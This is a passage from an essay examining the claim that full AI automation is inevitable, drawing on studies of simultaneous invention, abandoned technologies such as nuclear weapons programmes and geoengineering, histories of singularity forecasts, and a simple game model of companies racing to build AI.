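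Those who make this claim accept that governments can delay a technology, or restrict one that has good substitutes. But they think nobody can prevent one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and that a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind. They also doubt that AI will remain a tool for human workers, because even the best vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Since they expect full automation to bring medical cures, great wealth and perhaps an end to chronic pain, they conclude that people should speed it up.

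They regard the outcome as inevitable, and largely its form as well, since they expect humanity to develop the same technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever it chooses. They do not regard the date as inevitable. They have much more evidence for the first claim than for the second, which needs evidence of a different kind.

### How often people invent the same thing

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway, and suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. In 1961 the sociologist Robert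 Merton counted 261 examples of multiple discovery. He noted that scholars had repeatedly and independently discovered the phenomenon since the early nineteenth century.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley concludes from such evidence that the United States should grant very few patents, and certainly not 200,000 a year, if patents are meant to reward only inventions that nobody else in the field could have made.

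But a list of examples can't show how common independent discovery is. The economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the people who compiled these lists counted inventions made by several people separately, but not those made by only one. Studies that count both kinds find much lower rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they work out, separate teams had solved the same structure in 2.9 per cent of cases. Disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02 per cent of American patents.

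Treated as constant hazard rates, such figures give a rough idea of how long the world would wait if the first inventor gave up.

| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (a patented invention, on one rough estimate) | 85% | 125 years |
| 2.5% (a typical scientific paper) | 60% | 40 years |
| 10% (an important idea, as Clancy imagines it) | 12% | 10 years |
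| 50% (a prize that several rich teams are chasing) | almost none | 2 years |

The low rates may be misleading, because people usually stop looking for something once they hear somebody has found it. The same problem makes it hard to know whether a second abolition movement would have arisen without the British one. But Clancy thinks famous inventions have so many inventors mainly because more people look for what is obviously important. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that multiple invention was extremely common.

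Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow back in much the same place, though its branches and twigs might not. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the topics the two groups studied drifted further apart every year until the war ended. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis showed a Soviet colleague a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years, and found that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

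Everyone can see that AI is important, so it belongs to the trunk. If one company gave up, others would build much the same thing fairly soon. This shows that no single company is indispensable, but not that all the companies together, or the governments that regulate them, would be unable to stop development. Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought discoveries become virtually inevitable only when the necessary knowledge exists and a fair number of investigators are focused on the problem. People can influence how many investigators focus on AI.

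### What isolated societies had in common

The wheel is an awkward example for Barnett and colleagues, who include it among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts to use on them. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state with a complex bureaucracy, which is another of Barnett and colleagues' examples.

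Farming is a stronger case. Ord thinks it was bound to arise because it did so in at least five places. But people in those places took it up thousands of years apart, which is evidence that its date was not inevitable.

Societies that follow similar paths can also meet very different fates. The Aztecs and the Spanish may have been on the same technological path, but the Spanish already had guns and steel, and they conquered the Aztec capital within three years of Cortés's arrival.

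Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, concludes that history has a strong but limited influence on technology. He thinks people can do a lot to change the timing, order and details of what they invent, but that the major technologies will probably be invented eventually in some form.

### Technologies people did without

Barnett and colleagues discuss two well-known exceptions. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because people could burn coal or gas instead. They accept human cloning as a counterexample so far, but cloned children, like edited ones, would take decades to give a country any advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about a generation. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else could replace them and many countries built them.

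*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Once physicists understood fission, somebody was probably going to build a bomb, but it was still undecided how many countries would have one and what they would do with it.

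Maas also describes long delays that are hard to reconcile with the idea that inventions quickly follow once they are possible. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have lost decades because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach. Other examples are weaker. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. He has collected about 160 candidate cases and warns that many need much more analysis. His list has the same limitation as Ogburn and Thomas's, since nobody knows how many technologies it should be compared with.

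The size of the benefits people gave up is more informative. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have largely prevented even the research. Delay can also change which technology people adopt. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so the restrictions helped to make nuclear power uncompetitive.

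AI Impacts acknowledges that these examples also differ from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. No company had a trillion dollars to gain from cooling the planet, because the benefits would be spread across billions of people, whereas AI companies can charge for what they make. Many researchers have also already committed their careers to AI, and an inspector may find it hard to tell a data centre training a model from one updating a search engine.

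Drago objects that the Mechanize argument can't be proved wrong. If people develop a technology, Mechanize can say that its advantage was decisive, and if they don't, that its advantage was too small or too slow. Mechanize could answer this by stating in advance how large an advantage has to be, and how many years of restraint would count against its claim. The historical record gives little hope that humanity could do without advanced AI forever, but it shows that people can put off valuable technologies for decades.

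Barnett and colleagues treat such a delay as a minor qualification, but they concede one of about thirty years for cloning. In the earlier example, where research halves a 20 per cent risk of extinction every five years, a delay of thirty years would reduce the risk to 0.3 per cent.

### What haste could gain

If the date of full automation is fixed, trying to hasten it achieves nothing. If the date can move, an engineer who joins Mechanize gains only however much sooner the company makes it arrive, which the evidence of simultaneous invention suggests is not much. The essay gives the example of the jet engine. The German engineer Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran one in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April, so without von Ohain the first run would have come a month later.

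Drago thinks individual decisions have mattered much more than that. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and Google published the design behind modern language models although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He believes choices like these brought general AI decades closer. If he is right, one company's haste could have a large effect, but the course of AI is also much less settled than the essay claims.

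About 5 million people die each month, and if AI arrived a month earlier, the medicine it developed might save many of them. But that would also leave a month less to make AI safe. If AI carried the same 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, halving every five years, arriving a month early would save at most about 0.06 per cent of the people now alive and raise that risk by about 0.23 percentage points.

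The claim of inevitability does not strengthen the case for haste. Causing full automation in a world that might otherwise never have it would do far more good, or far more harm, than making it arrive early, so inevitability makes what Mechanize does matter less. Whether to hurry depends on whether full automation would be good, and the essay has only a few sentences about that. Keller accepts much of technological determinism but, in the reply *Water Above the Ocean*, calls this part a token fantasy and asks Mechanize to make the case properly.

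Drago named his essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. He thinks a belief in inevitability lets engineers feel blameless, and that Mechanize promotes it because it needs to recruit them. He also argues that people who truly thought their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. That last point is unfair, since someone can sensibly work to bring about a good outcome sooner, even if it is certain. A commercial motive also doesn't make an argument false, and Drago has himself co-founded an AI company, Workshop Labs.

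### When inevitability makes early work more valuable

Keller compares automation to the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern distant colonies forever, so Canada, India and the American colonies were all going to become independent. Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Someone who knew in 1930 that India would become independent would still have had good reason to try to influence how it happened.

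The same reasoning applies to AI. Let p be the chance that full automation happens, s the amount by which some work raises the chance that it takes a better form, and g the difference in value between the better and the worse form. The work is then worth

p × s × g

In the worked example at the beginning, cutting the chance of a bad outcome by one percentage point saved 100,000 units of suffering because the transformation was certain to come. If it had only an even chance of coming, the same work would save 50,000. Greater certainty that the transformation will come therefore makes work on its form more valuable. It also makes campaigns to prevent the transformation less valuable, since they are worth nothing if they are bound to fail.

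Work on the form the transformation takes loses its value only if that form is fixed too. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that it is fixed should still expect the work to save 10,000 units, whereas bringing the transformation forward by a year saves 100. But the comparison depends on how much the work can achieve, and if it can cut the chance of a bad outcome by only a hundredth of a percentage point, its expected saving is also 100 units.

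Barnett and colleagues argue that automation will eventually take the form of robots working without human helpers, because that will be cheaper. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle who will own the robots or whether the systems that run them will be able to suffer. Keller worries most about political power. Rulers who can live off oil have less need to treat their citizens well, and a government that no longer needs anybody's labour might have less need still. But Keller also thinks delay can do harm, and expects campaigns against self-driving cars to lead to deaths.

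Drago thinks the form could become harder to change soon. While most people still earn wages, they will pay for tools that help them compete with machines, so companies have a reason to build them. Once enough people have lost their jobs, that market may shrink and the tools may never become competitive. He compares this with renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Those subsidies worked, but fossil fuels were not improving as fast as AI is.

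Speeding up some technologies relative to others is called differential technological development. In his Forethought essay on progress, Ord points out that if advancing everything together would be harmful but advancing some parts would help, advancing the remaining parts must be even more harmful. The right course might then be to speed up moral and institutional progress and perhaps to slow some technology down.

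Clancy's work suggests that an early effort might add most by pursuing discoveries whose importance people recognise only afterwards. Few researchers are looking for these, so they are the most likely to go unmade for decades. A neglected idea about how to control AI, or how to tell whether it suffers, could easily be one of them, whereas several teams will be racing to build a more capable model.

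The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. He sees a race between people building technology for coordination and people making human labour worthless. But better coordination could take a century, and full automation may arrive sooner. His objection is therefore a reason to start working on coordination early, but it doesn't show that coordination will improve in time.

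### How AI came to be called inevitable

Predictions of an unstoppable transformation are much older than modern AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces them to the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

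In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity, a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, was inevitable. He could not predict how it would happen and did not think this mattered. Ten years later he added that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines, because whoever built them first would gain so much. The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to give the claim a firmer basis. He accepted that each technology eventually stops improving, but argued that a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He traced the pattern back to the Big Bang and expected humans and machines to merge in the 2040s.

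Bostrom made the more cautious claim that superintelligence was likely, and relied on surveys of experts instead of historical curves. Fisher and Severini doubt that this removed the older influence. Only 31 per cent of the people approached for one survey replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's researchers had organised. People who attend conferences on human-level AI probably expect it more than others do.

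The sceptics have not forecast well either. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, thinks growth always levels off, and in 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent of the population. It is now about 92 per cent in the United States. Some economists have argued that AI trained on human work will only imitate it, but this objection has become much weaker as AI has improved.

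Fisher and Severini think the disagreement comes down to questions that science cannot settle, such as how far back in history to look for a trend. That goes too far for the narrower question of whether machines can do a particular job, which anyone can test. Their view applies better to the claim that progress must continue along a certain curve, since a curve that has fit the past may not fit the future.

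They also argue that if advanced AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Suppose, for example, that two companies can each race or hold back. If both hold back, neither gains nor loses. A company that races loses 5 units whatever its rival does, because the danger outweighs its profit. A company that holds back while its rival races loses 20, because it faces the danger and also loses its customers. If q is the chance that the rival will race, holding back loses 20q units on average, and racing loses 5. A company should therefore race if it thinks q is above one in four.

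If each company believes the other will almost certainly race, both race and each loses 5. If each trusts the other to hold back, neither races. The technology and incentives are the same in both cases, and only the companies' expectations differ. An essay that persuades them that the race is inevitable could therefore help cause it.

A company's expectations about its rivals matter less if the prize for racing alone is larger. If the prize were 10 units, the company would race even against a rival that was sure to hold back, so only a rule that made racing unprofitable would stop it, not a change in its expectations. The executives who backed the pacing proposals of 2026 asked for rules that bind every company, which could work whether the prize is large or small.
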